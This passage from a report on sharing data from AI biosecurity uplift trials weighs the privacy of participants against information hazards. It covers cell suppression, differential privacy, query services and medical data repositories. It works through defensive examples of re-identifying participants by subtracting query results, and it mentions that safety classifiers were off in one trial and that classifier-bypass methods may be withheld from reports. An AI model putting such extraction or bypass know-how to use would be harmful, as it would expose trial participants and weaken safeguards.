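Reweighting gives the most influence to participants who resemble attackers but are rare in the sample. Their rarity also makes them the easiest to recognise. In a trial of beginners, for example, others in the trial would probably remember the few who already knew how to handle the equipment.

An invented trial with 75 people in each arm shows the conflict.

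| Laboratory experience | Control arm | AI arm | Uplift | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 points | 20% |
| Some | 6 of 20 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 20 points | 30% |
| Much | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 40 points | 50% |

For this target population, the uplift is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 28 points. Each person with much experience counts 25 times as much as a person with none (0.5/5 compared with 0.2/50). But a minimum of 11 people per row rules out publishing the row for people with much experience, which has only 5.

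The team could merge it with the row above. The merged group has 8 successes out of 25 in the control arm and 14 out of 25 in the AI arm, an uplift of 24 points. It represents 80% of attackers, so the estimate becomes 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 24 = 21 points. This estimate is too low because only one in five people in the merged group has much experience, compared with five in eight of the attackers it represents.

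The team could instead leave the row out. If an analyst then rescales the other two shares to 40% and 60%, the result is 16 points, but it describes only half of the attackers. Without assuming anything about the missing row, the analyst knows only that the published rows contribute 8 points and that the missing row could add or subtract up to 50. Leaving the row out may also fail to hide it. If the paper gives the totals for each arm, 13 of 75 and 24 of 75, readers can subtract the published rows and recover "2 of 5" and "4 of 5". To prevent this, the team would have to withhold a second row or the totals as well.

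| Release | Estimated uplift | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All three rows | 28 points | 29 points |
| "Some" and "much" merged | 21 points | 22 points |
| "Much" left out, shares rescaled | 16 points | 19 points |

The margin of error shrinks as the estimate gets worse, because it doesn't include the bias from merging or omitting people. A reader who saw only the last two columns might think the bottom row was the best estimate.

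Merging is defensible when a trial is this small. Half of the full table's estimate comes from five people per arm, so its standard error is 15 points. If the success rates in the invented table were true, merging would add a bias of 7 points but reduce the standard error to 11, for a typical error of about 13 points. An analyst might therefore merge the rows even with no concern for privacy.

The argument fails once several teams repeat the trial, because chance errors average out and the bias doesn't. By the third repetition, the unmerged rows would give the better estimate, with a typical error of 8.6 points compared with 9.3 for the merged rows. The three trials together would also have 15 people with much experience in each arm, which meets the minimum of 11 for publishing that row. Teams that run the same protocol could avoid much of the conflict by publishing one joint table instead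 of separate ones.

### Adding noise to the results

Differential privacy replaces a minimum cell size with random noise. It limits what a reader can learn about one person, regardless of what the reader already knows. Let $M$ be the procedure that produces the published figures, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two versions of the data that differ only in one person's entry. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs $S$,

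$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, also called the privacy budget, controls the strength of the protection. With $\varepsilon = 1$, changing one person's result from failure to success makes no output more than 2.7 times as likely. A reader who knows only Active Site's overall result would give each participant a 6% chance of having completed the core sequence. Further figures about the core sequence, if published with this guarantee, could raise that estimate to at most 15%.

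To publish a count of successes, the team adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a spread of $1/\varepsilon$. Suppose six of the ten people in one cell and arm succeed. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise changes the count by one person on average, which is 0.10 on the scale of the success rate. The sampling error of a 60% rate among ten people is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10}} \approx 0.15$$

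When both are expressed as standard deviations, the noise, at 0.14, is nearly equal to the existing uncertainty, and the combined error is 0.21. The noise looks smaller if the two figures are not both standard deviations.

This calculation treats the number of people in each cell as public and protects only their results. Each participant belongs to a single cell and arm, so the team can use the full privacy budget in every cell. If the team reports several outcomes, it has to divide the budget among them because each participant contributes to all of them, and the noise grows in proportion.

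| Outcomes published | Budget for each | Noise | Noise and sampling error together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Active Site has six outcomes, counting the core sequence and each of the five tasks. Publishing all of them with a total privacy budget of 1 would add noise of 0.85 to success rates that range from 0 to 1. The team would have to publish only one or two outcomes or accept weaker protection.

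The noise also distorts the results for rare kinds of participants most. In the invented trial above, adding noise to every count for a single outcome would widen the margin of error from 29 to 49 points, and about 98% of the added variance would come from the ten people with much experience. Unlike the merged estimate, this one would still be right on average, and analysts could include the noise in their interval because the team would publish the noise distribution.

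The noise added by differential privacy is mostly a problem for small cells. In a cell with 100 people per arm, the noise for one outcome is 0.014 and the sampling error is 0.049, so the noise adds little to the total error. The US Census Bureau could use differential privacy for the 2020 census because it was counting a whole country. For a trial with 150 people, merging a few cells usually loses less information than adding noise.

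### What identification could do to a participant

None of the uplift trials discussed so far reports that anyone identified a participant, and the evidence of harm comes from other kinds of data. In 2006, AOL published the search histories of about 650,000 users under numbers instead of names. Within days, New York Times reporters traced one history to a widow in Georgia. Ko and colleagues recently gave an AI agent 40 of these histories, chosen because they contained repeated clues, and confirmed the identities of ten people. They point out that once a history is linked to a name, searches about illness, debt or legal trouble become part of that person's biography.

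Li lists what could happen to the scientists in Anthropic's interviews, including distress, doubts about their research and friction with colleagues they had criticised. These predictions are reasonable, but Li doesn't report that any came true.

For uplift trials, any harm from being identified, beyond embarrassment, is conjecture. The obvious risk is to someone shown to have succeeded at a sensitive task. A news story about an amateur who "made a virus with ChatGPT" could hurt a student's chances in job interviews, visa applications and security checks, even though the virus was harmless and gene therapy laboratories make it routinely. It is less plausible that terrorists would use a trial's results to find recruits, because university websites already list thousands of people with far more skill, along with their e-mail addresses.

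The participants in Amazon's study may face more harm if they are identified. They played a violent extremist and wrote attack plans in the first person, using sentences that began "I will acquire". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that the team also recorded participants' citizenship and their military and organisational affiliations. If someone leaked such a plan with a name attached, it could look like evidence of a crime. A cell table of average ratings would not include the plans or anyone's name.

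How much identification would harm a participant depends mostly on what the data contain. Identifying someone from a table would reveal much less than identifying them from a chat log or an attack plan. A team could reasonably accept a smaller minimum number of participants per table cell when reporting success at cell culture than when reporting completion of the core sequence.

### What the law and ethics boards permit

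The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about people who could be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology involved. The law does not cover anonymous information, so a team can publish a table in which each cell covers many participants without asking them again. As AI agents make it cheaper to identify people, less information will count as anonymous.

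Records with codes in place of names are still personal data for a team that holds the key to the codes. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such records may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. This makes it easier to share them with a carefully chosen analyst than to post them online. The GDPR allows the reuse of personal data for research under safeguards, with stricter conditions for details such as ethnicity. The regulation would rarely apply to an American organisation that recruits volunteers in Boston, but a similar trial in Berlin would have to follow it.

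The Common Rule is the main set of US rules for research on people, and it applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Under the rule, information is identifiable if an investigator can readily work out whose it is. Research on records that are not identifiable needs no new consent. Since a revision took effect in 2018, consent forms for studies that collect identifiable information must state whether the team might remove the identifiers and share the data for future research. At least every four years, the agencies must also reconsider what counts as identifiable, with advice from experts on re-identification.

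Private donors paid for the Active Site trial, so the Common Rule may not have applied to it. An independent ethics board run by the company Advarra still approved the protocol, and all participants gave written consent. Hong and colleagues report that the recruitment and consent materials stressed that taking part was voluntary, but they don't report what those materials promised about data sharing. The Amazon paper mentions neither a consent form nor an ethics board.

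The US privacy rule for health records, issued under HIPAA, is a poor guide for uplift trials. It applies to health providers and insurers, and one way to comply is to delete 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and full dates. A file of volunteers' ages, degrees and laboratory experience could meet that standard and still let a classmate identify one of them.

### What to tell volunteers at enrolment

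A careless promise to participants can rule out sharing that the law would permit. If researchers promise on a consent form that only their team will ever see the data, they can't honestly give records to an outside analyst, however well the records are protected. Participants who consent to publication may still expect anonymity, as the dispute over Anthropic's interviews shows. When Li reported the re-identifications, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying details. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had assured members of one group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, which they could reasonably have taken as a promise of anonymity.

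A form for an uplift trial should therefore describe the planned release and its risk in the same place. For example:

> We will publish tables that group participants by laboratory experience, education and skill with AI, and show how many were in each group and how many succeeded. Someone who knows you took part may be able to work out your result from these tables. We may also let approved researchers analyse individual records without names, under a contract that forbids them from identifying you. We will not publish your chat logs, search history or notebook.

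Telling volunteers about the risk might put off a few, but it could reassure others. El Emam, Buckeridge and colleagues write in *The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics* (2011) that people are more comfortable with researchers using their health data when the risk of re-identification is low. A team that has set a minimum cell size before enrolment can state the risk in numbers.

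Agreeing to be included in the table should be a condition of taking part, because people who refused would be missing from it and might differ from the rest in ways that affect the uplift. Participants could choose separately whether to share their individual records. But if the team published a table of all participants and a file of those who agreed to share, anyone could subtract one from the other to get the results of those who refused. To prevent this, the team could base both releases on the same people or keep the file under controlled access.

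A team whose trial has already finished has fewer options. Most consent forms allow researchers to publish aggregate results, which include a cell table with large groups. To publish smaller groups or individual records, the team would have to ask its ethics board, which might require it to contact the participants again. Contacting 153 people recruited from one city is feasible for the first year or two, before students graduate and their university e-mail addresses stop working.

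## What trial data could tell an attacker

A table of trial results that identifies no participants could still help someone plan an attack, for example by showing at which stage an AI system helps most. This is an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk of harm from spreading true information. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop alone, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing to facts that are already public. Attackers have many methods to choose from, so a hint about which ones are promising saves them a lot of searching.

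A 1999 memo is a well-known example of an attention hazard. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison published the memo in *The Atlantic* in 2004. Al-Qaeda then started a small biological programme after the memo was written, but it isn't known to have produced a working weapon.

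A cell table contains no instructions, so it is mainly a possible attention hazard. Other parts of a trial's data could be data hazards.

### What each field reveals

| Field | Does reweighting use it? | What could an attacker learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Participant characteristics | Yes | With results, which backgrounds help |
| Arm | Yes | With results, whether AI helps |
| Success or failure | Yes | How hard the task is |
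| Stage names | Only to interpret the result | Which parts of an attack are hardest, and where AI helps |
| Times | Only if time is the outcome | How long to allow |
| Errors | No | What goes wrong and how to avoid it |
| Model version and safeguards | Only to interpret the result | Which models help, and which safeguards fail |
| Conversation logs | No | Which questions got useful answers |
| Task materials | No | Possibly instructions |

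The first three fields make up the cell table. They become informative only in combination, and mostly once someone adds the stage names.

The number of failed attempts tells an attacker little, but a description of each mistake and its solution would be a troubleshooting guide. A working method for getting past safety classifiers would also help an attacker, unlike the fact that the classifiers were off in the Active Site trial. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to omit bypass methods from public reports if they share them with at least one third party, such as a government AI institute.

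Conversation logs are probably the most hazardous field, since they may contain the exact answers that helped people succeed. Their volume also makes them hard to check before release. In the Active Site trial, people in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 65,000 in total. But Paskov and colleagues' interviewees value logs for checking what participants did and how much AI help they received.

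The risk of publishing task materials depends on the trial's design. Hong and colleagues kept the tasks biologically separate from one another and used no dangerous pathogens. The attack plans from Amazon's study would be riskier to publish, because together with the experts' ratings they would show an attacker which ideas experts considered workable.

### The argument for withholding the cell table

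Logs and task materials are easy to withhold because reweighting doesn't need them. The harder question is whether a team should also withhold the cell table. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The table shows who gains most from AI, and at which stage.
2. An attacker could act on this.
3. The information isn't already known.
4. The harm from releasing it outweighs the value of outside checking.

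The table is meant to show who gains most, so the first premise is true of a large enough trial, but it is doubtful for one with 153 people. Suppose a trial of that size has four equal cells, and half of the control arm succeeds in each. AI adds 20 percentage points in one cell and 5 in the other three. The cell with the largest true uplift would show the largest measured uplift only about 53% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. With ten times as many people, the figure would be about 95%. An attacker with no better information might still find the smaller trial's weaker hint useful. But the Active Site trial doesn't offer a clear hint, since Hong and colleagues found no effect modifiers.

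An attacker would also have to be able to use the information. An organised group could give each stage to the member most likely to succeed at it, or hire an expert for a stage where AI is little help, but it hardly needs trial data to know that trained people are useful. A lone attacker has fewer options, because nobody can quickly acquire a different education. People can also learn more about whether a model helps them by trying it than by reading an average for strangers. The results may even mislead attackers, because the Active Site trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a stage that was easy in the trial could be the hardest one outside it.

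Trial results can also discourage attackers. Only nine of Active Site's participants completed the core sequence, despite having weeks to try in a well-equipped laboratory. But Bostrom would point out that demonstrating success can encourage imitation.

The third premise largely fails for the Active Site trial because so much about the trial is already public. Hong and colleagues name the stages and report each arm's success rate, typical number of attempts and progress through 22 steps. They also report that the median time to success at cell culture was 31 days with AI and 45 days without, and explain that AI was less useful for DNA assembly because the models often gave wrong answers. A cell table would add only the breakdown by type of participant.

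The best defence of the premise is Bostrom's warning that public facts can do more harm when someone draws attention to them. But this applies more to an abstract or a press release than to a table of counts in an appendix. Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. If a team announced that it had withheld one stage's results because they were too dangerous, attackers would know which stage to study.

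The fourth premise is the hardest to judge. In its favour, a team can't take back a published table, and a single successful biological attack could kill a great many people. Outsiders could also do some of their checking under restricted access.

But outside checking can prevent attacks. If a trial of novices finds little uplift while experienced attackers gain a lot, the developer may choose safeguards that are too weak, and attackers can then benefit without seeing any trial data. Companies have also presented safety evidence selectively. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests.

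An invented example shows which quantities the disagreement depends on. Suppose publishing the table would increase the risk of a successful attack by 1% of its current level, but there is a 5% chance that outside analysis would persuade the developer to add safeguards that cut the risk by 30%. The expected reduction is 0.05 × 30% = 1.5%, so publishing lowers the risk by about 0.5%. If the chance is only 2%, the expected reduction is 0.6%, and publishing raises the risk by about 0.4%. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and Bostrom explicitly leaves the weighing of harms against benefits to others.

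The argument is too weak to justify withholding a cell table for the Active Site trial, because the table would add little that an attacker could use. The argument would be stronger for a trial with thousands of participants, or for one in which experts attempted a stage that nobody had studied publicly, because the results could be both precise and new.

### Replacing stage names with codes

A team worried about attention hazards could publish a separate cell table for each stage but label the stages A, B and C. The reweighting formula doesn't use the stages' names, so hiding them wouldn't change the uplift an analyst calculates for each stage. But the analyst would have difficulty using the results in a model of an attack without knowing which stage each label refers to.

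Attackers may need different stages, since one might have to do everything alone while another might buy the product of one stage from a commercial supplier. Suppose a trial has three stages, and success at one is unrelated to success at the others. After reweighting, AI raises the success rate from 40% to 60% at stage A and from 30% to 45% at stage C, but the rate at stage B is 20% with or without AI.

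| What the attacker has to do | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 2.4% | 5.4% | 3 points | 2.25 |
| B and C | 6% | 9% | 3 points | 1.5 |
| A and C | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
| A and B | 8% | 12% | 4 points | 1.5 |

Without the stage names, an analyst who knows that attackers can buy their way past one stage can't tell which code it has or which row to use, and can say only that the uplift is between 3 and 15 points. The analyst also can't judge how well each trial stage represents the real one, or decide whether a characteristic such as laboratory experience should matter for it.

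Replacing stage names with codes may not keep the names secret. If a team has already published results for each named stage, as Active Site has, anyone could add up the successes in the coded table and match the totals to the published ones. Codes can work only if the team has used them since its first publication. Even then, someone who knows the field might guess the names from the success rates, the time each stage took, and which stages participants had to pass before attempting others. An outside analyst could make the same guess but would have trouble defending an estimate based on it.

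As a compromise, the team could give each stage a broad label, such as "planning", "obtaining materials" or "production", that identifies its role in an attack without describing the task. These labels would be enough for many attack models. The team could also publish a cell table for completion of the whole sequence, which needs no stage names. Analysts could use that table to model attackers who must complete every stage, but not attackers who can skip one.

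### Combining several trials

A field that looks harmless in one trial can become informative when someone compares it with the same field in another. Suppose two trials use the same tasks and similar participants, and 30% succeed without AI in both. In the first, 45% succeed with a model whose safeguards are off. In the second, 44% succeed with the same model and its safeguards on. Together, these results suggest that the safeguards make almost no difference, which neither result shows alone. The developer urgently needs this information, but it would also be useful to an attacker.

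Comparisons could also show an attacker which model is most useful. The Active Site trial doesn't show this, because participants could switch freely between models. OpenAI's models generated about 42% of the model-written text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%, but heavy use of a model doesn't prove that it helped. A series of trials with one model each could rank the models at every stage. If every trial used the same participant categories, analysts could pool the data more easily, but an attacker could also more easily see which kinds of people benefit most from which model.

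Information about a particular model loses value to an attacker when the developer withdraws that model, often within a year or two. A team could hold back a sensitive comparison until then. The comparison would come too late to inform the decision to release the model, but analysts could still use it to study which characteristics affect uplift. Waiting would not help with open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, or with facts about the stages themselves. A laboratory task that is hard for beginners is likely to remain hard when the next model comes out, unless that model is much better at teaching it.

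A reviewer who considers one trial at a time would miss these combinations. Before approving a release, the reviewer should compare it with what other teams have published, especially on the same tasks. This comparison may also favour disclosure by showing that the supposedly sensitive information is already public.

### Who decides, and by what rule

Active Site left the decision to an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. According to Hong and colleagues, the board assessed the possible ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. The board included one representative each from two of the trial's funders, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. A representative of AI companies might have an interest in how uplift results appear, but the paper is detailed enough to suggest that the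 board didn't insist on much secrecy. The paper doesn't explain how the board weighed the risks, so other teams have to work out for themselves why it was acceptable to publish named stages and step-by-step progress.

In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer may leave sensitive details out of a public report if it gives them to an independent body and prints a statement from that body. Their examples include detailed instructions for acquiring chemical or biological weapons or for carrying out critical parts of an attack, and details about specific pathogens that aren't widely known. They also show how a developer can publish a test question with the dangerous parts blacked out but still indicate how long and difficult the answer is.

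A cell table doesn't fit any of these examples. However, the standard also lets developers withhold other information when they reasonably believe that publishing it would be against the public interest, so a developer could try to classify the table as sensitive. The independent body's statement could then confirm that the developer had calculated the average uplift correctly, but a reader who expects a different population of attackers would still lack the uplift for that population. The standard doesn't cover uplift studies, and the preliminary advice for them is to disclose as much about the task's design as information hazards allow, which leaves a lot to the team's judgement.

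Teams that err on the side of secrecy can leave out details that readers need. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they answered multiple-choice questions or planned something in detail. Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models as one that omits important methods because of safety concerns. A time limit seems unlikely to help an attacker, but readers can't interpret an uplift figure without it.

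Another interviewee recommended advisory boards like Active Site's, with national security advisers for studies of bioterrorism. The interviewees saw disclosure as deciding how much detail to give each audience, rather than publishing everything or nothing. That approach suits uplift trials because some of their data fields are much more hazardous to release than others.

Teams also withhold data for commercial reasons. One interviewee said that researchers can secure the right to publish in their contracts, though their success may depend on how much they rely on the developer. Outsiders can't tell whether a result was withheld to protect the public or to protect a company. A team can show them by listing the fields it withheld and the reason for each. An independent expert could check a specific reason, such as "We withheld the conversation logs because they contain hazardous answers",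 by reading a sample, but couldn't check a general reference to security.

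## Ways of giving outside analysts access

A research team that can't safely publish a full cell table can still let outsiders reweight its results. It could publish a coarser table, or synthetic records, which describe invented participants who resemble the real ones as a group. It could also let approved analysts use the real records inside a secure computer system, or set up a query service that accepts an analyst's target population and returns only the reweighted uplift. Analysts could also ask whoever holds the records, such as the developer or a government institute, to do the calculation.

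| Arrangement | What the analyst can calculate | What could leak | Who controls the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public table with merged cells | Uplift for any mix of the merged cells | Results of small groups, if readers can subtract totals | The analyst, once the team has chosen the cells |
| Synthetic records | Anything, but reliably only what the generating model captured | Results of rare participants whom the model copies closely | The analyst, within the limits of the team's model |
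| Controlled access | Anything the records support | Whole records, if an analyst copies them | The analyst, subject to approval and checks on output |
| Query service | Uplift for target populations that the rules allow | Results of small cells, through combined queries | The operator, who sets the rules |
| Reweighting on request | Whatever the holder agrees to run | Little beyond the answers | The developer or institute |

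### Merged tables and synthetic records

A public table costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can use it to check an estimate without asking permission. Its drawback is that merging groups biases the estimate. In the invented trial with only five highly experienced people per arm, merging them with the moderately experienced group lowered the estimate from 28 points to 21. The team also has to stick to one way of merging. If it published one table that combined "some" and "much" experience and another that combined "none" and "some", readers could subtract the second table's merged row from the first table's totals and recover the results of the five highly experienced people in each arm.

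The team makes synthetic records by fitting a statistical model to the real ones and using it to generate participants, each with covariates, a trial arm and a result. The file looks like the real one but contains only the patterns that the model captured. In the invented trial B, if the model left out the interaction between laboratory experience and AI skill, an analyst using the synthetic records would get 20 points instead of 8, the same error that the regression without that interaction produced.

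A more detailed model avoids this error but brings back the privacy problem. If only one person in the AI arm had much experience and that person succeeded, a model that follows the data closely will generate only successes for such participants.

The number of synthetic records also affects the standard error. The 200-person trial that introduced reweighting gave a standard error of 11.4 points. With 200 synthetic records it would be about 16, because generating the records adds random variation. With 20,000 synthetic records this extra variation almost disappears, but software that treats them as real participants would report a standard error of 1.1 points, about a tenth of the correct value.

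Synthetic records are more useful for preparing an analysis than for producing the final estimate. An analyst can write and test code on them, and the team can then run the code on the real records. The US Census Bureau has done this with a synthetic version of a file that links survey answers to earnings and benefit records.

### How a query service works

The same 200-person trial can show how a query service would handle a request.

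1. The team loads the records and publishes a list of the cells and outcomes. Here the cells are "no laboratory experience" and "some laboratory experience".
2. The analyst chooses an outcome and submits target shares, such as 25% and 75%.
3. The system checks that the shares add up to 100% and that every cell with a share above zero has people in both arms.
4. It calculates the estimate, 20 points, and the standard error, 11.4 points.
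5. It applies its disclosure rules. It might refuse if one participant would count for too much, or if the answer would reveal a small cell when combined with earlier answers.
6. It stores the query and releases the result, perhaps rounded or with noise added, or gives the reason for refusing.

The analyst never sees a record or a count, but has to accept the team's categories, as with a published table, and the operator's decisions about which populations are acceptable.

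### Extracting individual results

Without safeguards, a service that reweights results for analysts would reveal individual participants' outcomes. If a cell contains one person in each arm, an analyst can give that cell a share of 100%, and the answer will be +100, 0 or −100 percentage points. An answer of +100 means that the person with AI succeeded and the person without it failed, and −100 means the reverse. An answer of 0 means that both succeeded or both failed, and the analyst can tell which if the service also reports each arm's success rate, as it must for analysts to calculate a ratio.

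Reporting the standard error also reveals more about the outcomes. If a cell has five people per arm and the service reports an uplift of 40 points, the number of successes without and with AI could be 0 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, or 3 and 5. If the service also reports a standard error of 28 points, only 1 and 3 or 2 and 4 are possible.

A rule against putting much weight on a small cell doesn't solve the problem, because an analyst can subtract one answer from another. In the invented trial with five highly experienced people per arm, the uplifts were 10, 20 and 40 points for people with no, some and much experience. An analyst who doesn't know these figures could ask for the uplift in two populations and take the difference.

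| Query | No experience | Some | Much | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0% | 10% | 13 points |
| Second | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 points |

Ten times the first answer minus nine times the second is 40 points, which is the uplift among the ten people with a lot of experience. Rounding the answers to whole points wouldn't hide this, because it could shift the result by at most 9.5 points, and with five people per arm the uplift can only be a multiple of 20.

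In general, each answer is a weighted sum of the cells' uplifts, so an analyst can calculate the uplift in each of eight cells from eight well-chosen queries. A service that answers unlimited queries without noise therefore protects participants little more than a published table would. It also can't reveal more than the full cell table, as long as the records don't change and analysts can choose only the shares. If analysts could define their own cells, someone who knew a participant's age and field of study could define a cell to isolate that person. If a participant withdrew their data, comparing answers to the same query before and after the withdrawal could also reveal that person's result.

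### Whether the defences work

The operator could cap each participant's influence, for example at 5% of their arm's result. For the target population in which half of attackers have much experience, each of the five people in that cell would count for 10%, so the service would refuse the request. The analyst could ask for at most 25% with much experience. At that limit, if the other two groups kept their relative sizes, the estimate would be 22 points instead of 28.

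A cap therefore blocks estimates for the populations least like the volunteers, where the trial's average is also least reliable. The loss is smaller than it seems, because the estimate without a cap has a margin of error of 29 points. But even a very wide interval is informative, so a refusal should at least come with a reason, such as "only five participants per arm belong to this group". The cap wouldn't have prevented the subtraction above, because the first query gave each of the five participants only 2% of the weight.

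Random noise protects against subtraction. To meet the differential privacy standard, it has to be large enough to hide the most influential participant. In the same example, one person can change the estimate by 10 points. With a privacy budget of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 14 points, and the margin of error rises from 29 to 40 points, even before adding noise to the standard error. A second question that depended as heavily on those five people would have to share the budget, and both margins would be 63 points. Adding noise once to every count in the cell table gives a margin of 49 points, and analysts can use that table for as many populations as they like. In this example, the noisy service gives a smaller margin than the noisy table only if nobody asks a second question.

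The service would also have to return the same noisy answer whenever someone repeated a query. Otherwise an analyst could average a hundred answers and reduce the noise from 14 points to 1.4.

With a log of past queries, the operator can refuse any new query whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would isolate a small group of participants. The check has to cover every analyst's queries, since two analysts could pool their answers, as well as the published headline result. An analyst's harmless query can therefore lead the operator to refuse another analyst's query months later.

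The operator could also require analysts to register their target populations and their reasons before they see any results. This would make a privacy attack more conspicuous, because it is hard to justify a population made up entirely of one rare kind of person. It would also discourage analysts from trying populations until they find a dramatic figure. But an honest analyst who doesn't know what share of attackers have laboratory experience will want estimates for several shares. In the 200-person trial, estimates for any two shares determine both cells' uplifts, so the honest analyst would make the same two requests as someone trying to violate participants' privacy. That is acceptable when the smaller cell has 20 people per arm, but no rule about analysts' intentions can make it safe when the cell has only one.

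A query service's remaining advantage over a merged table is small. For a target population with 60% no experience, 25% some and 15% much, a service that keeps the three groups separate would give an uplift estimate of 17 points, compared with 15.6 from the merged table. For a trial with 150 people, that difference hardly justifies building and policing a query system. A service would make more sense for a programme of trials that share the same categories.

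### The record of medical repositories

Medical researchers have let outsiders analyse trial records for more than a decade. The nonprofit platform Vivli (2026) listed 8,711 studies from 59 contributors on 1 October. CSDR's *Metrics* (2024) cover ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, where a group of drug companies shares its trial data. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project mainly handles trials by Johnson & Johnson. The project's totals appear in Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025), an interview with one of YODA's directors and a Johnson & Johnson manager.

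| Repository | Date of count | Requests received | Approved | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivli | October 2026 | 2,233 | 1,054 | 646 |
| CSDR | April 2024 | 757 | 484 | 129 |
| YODA | January 2025 | Not stated | 431 | 157 |

YODA's output has since grown. *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, a guide from DSDE at Yale's School of Public Health, reports 215 publications from 166 projects.

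Applicants drop out more often than reviewers reject them. Vivli counts 865 withdrawn requests and 281 denied ones, although its categories overlap. At CSDR, applicants withdrew or stopped responding in 218 cases before the data were ready, while the review panel rejected or advised resubmitting 91 proposals. Even after approval, many early YODA users treated the data as an "extra" project and never finished, co-director Joseph Ross told Clinical Leader. YODA now reviews projects every year and requires researchers to report their findings. It also asks for an analysis plan in advance, so that peer reviewers can check whether the published analysis followed it.

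Companies still control much of what outsiders can see. Vivli's *Reasons for Denial of Data Requests* (2025) lists requests that fell outside the contributor's own sharing policy. By September 2022, CSDR's 12 companies had said no to 1,034 and yes to 726 of the trials researchers asked about that weren't on the site. Companies have less power under YODA, where reviewers decide on each request independently and Johnson & Johnson then supplies the data, according to Johnson & Johnson's *Yale Open Data Access Project*.

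Access usually takes months. In the four CSDR cases from 2021 with a complete record, the median time from submission to access was five months. Papers based on company trials often state how long a request through Vivli will take. Approval alone takes two to three months on average for Eli Lilly, according to *Predictive biomarkers for survival benefit with ramucirumab in urothelial cancer*, and usually two to five months for Roche, according to *Werner helicase inhibitor for advanced microsatellite instability solid tumors*. *A hierarchical kidney outcome using win statistics in patients with heart failure* says that AstraZeneca may need up to a year to decide on a request, anonymise the data and share them.

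When clinical trials share participant data, their original investigators still do most of the further analysis. Taherifard, Hakimian and colleagues examined 294 Johnson & Johnson trials available through YODA in *Metrics of Primary and Secondary Publications of Clinical Trials With Data Shared*. They found 1,699 later papers that used participant-level data. The original investigators wrote 69% of these, and outsiders wrote the other 530. YODA counted only 157 publications at about the same time, so most of these outsiders must have obtained the data by another route, perhaps by working with the company. About three-quarters of the 1,699 papers pooled several trials, which is also the most promising use for small uplift trials.

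### Breaches

No breach at Vivli, YODA or CSDR appears to have become public. The most relevant failure happened at UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 volunteers but isn't a trial repository. In April 2026, sellers offered these data on an Alibaba website. Three research institutions in China had downloaded the data legitimately, according to AP's *Health data of 500,000 members of a UK project offered for sale* (2026). The files contained no names or addresses, but the British technology minister said they could include sex, month and year of birth, and lifestyle habits. He couldn't guarantee that nobody was identifiable. He said nobody had bought the data before Alibaba removed the listings.

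Vetting institutions and having them sign contracts didn't keep UK Biobank's data from being put up for sale. Financial Express' *Medical data of half a million British volunteers put up for sale* reports that approved researchers could download files to their own computers until late 2024. UK Biobank couldn't recall those copies when it later tightened access. After the sale came to light, it closed its research platform and planned an automated "airlock" to check files before they leave. In November 2026, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* reported that UK Biobank would reopen in phases, vet researchers and institutions more thoroughly, including their ability to manage data, and actively monitor for violations.

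An uplift trial should keep its participant records in a secure environment from the first day and never offer them for download. It also needs someone to check results before they leave that environment, because in a trial with 153 participants, even a regression with several interactions can reveal one person's result. Output review is one of the "five safes", along with checks on people, projects, data and settings, and Vivli's *News & Events* describes the five as an international standard.

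### Where the medical comparison fails

Vivli's studies have 731 participants on average, nearly five times as many as the Active Site trial. Rare disease trials are a closer match to it because they are small and their participants are easy to recognise. PHUSE's *Rare Disease Clinical Data Sharing* (2025), a white paper from an industry working group, examines how much the usual fears about re-identification apply when access to such data is controlled.

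Delay matters more for AI than for drugs. A drug may stay in use for decades, so an analysis that takes a year can still change how doctors prescribe it. In the Active Site trial, the available models changed within eight weeks. An outside estimate that arrives five months after a trial would usually come too late to affect the decision to release the model, though it could still influence the next model's safeguards.

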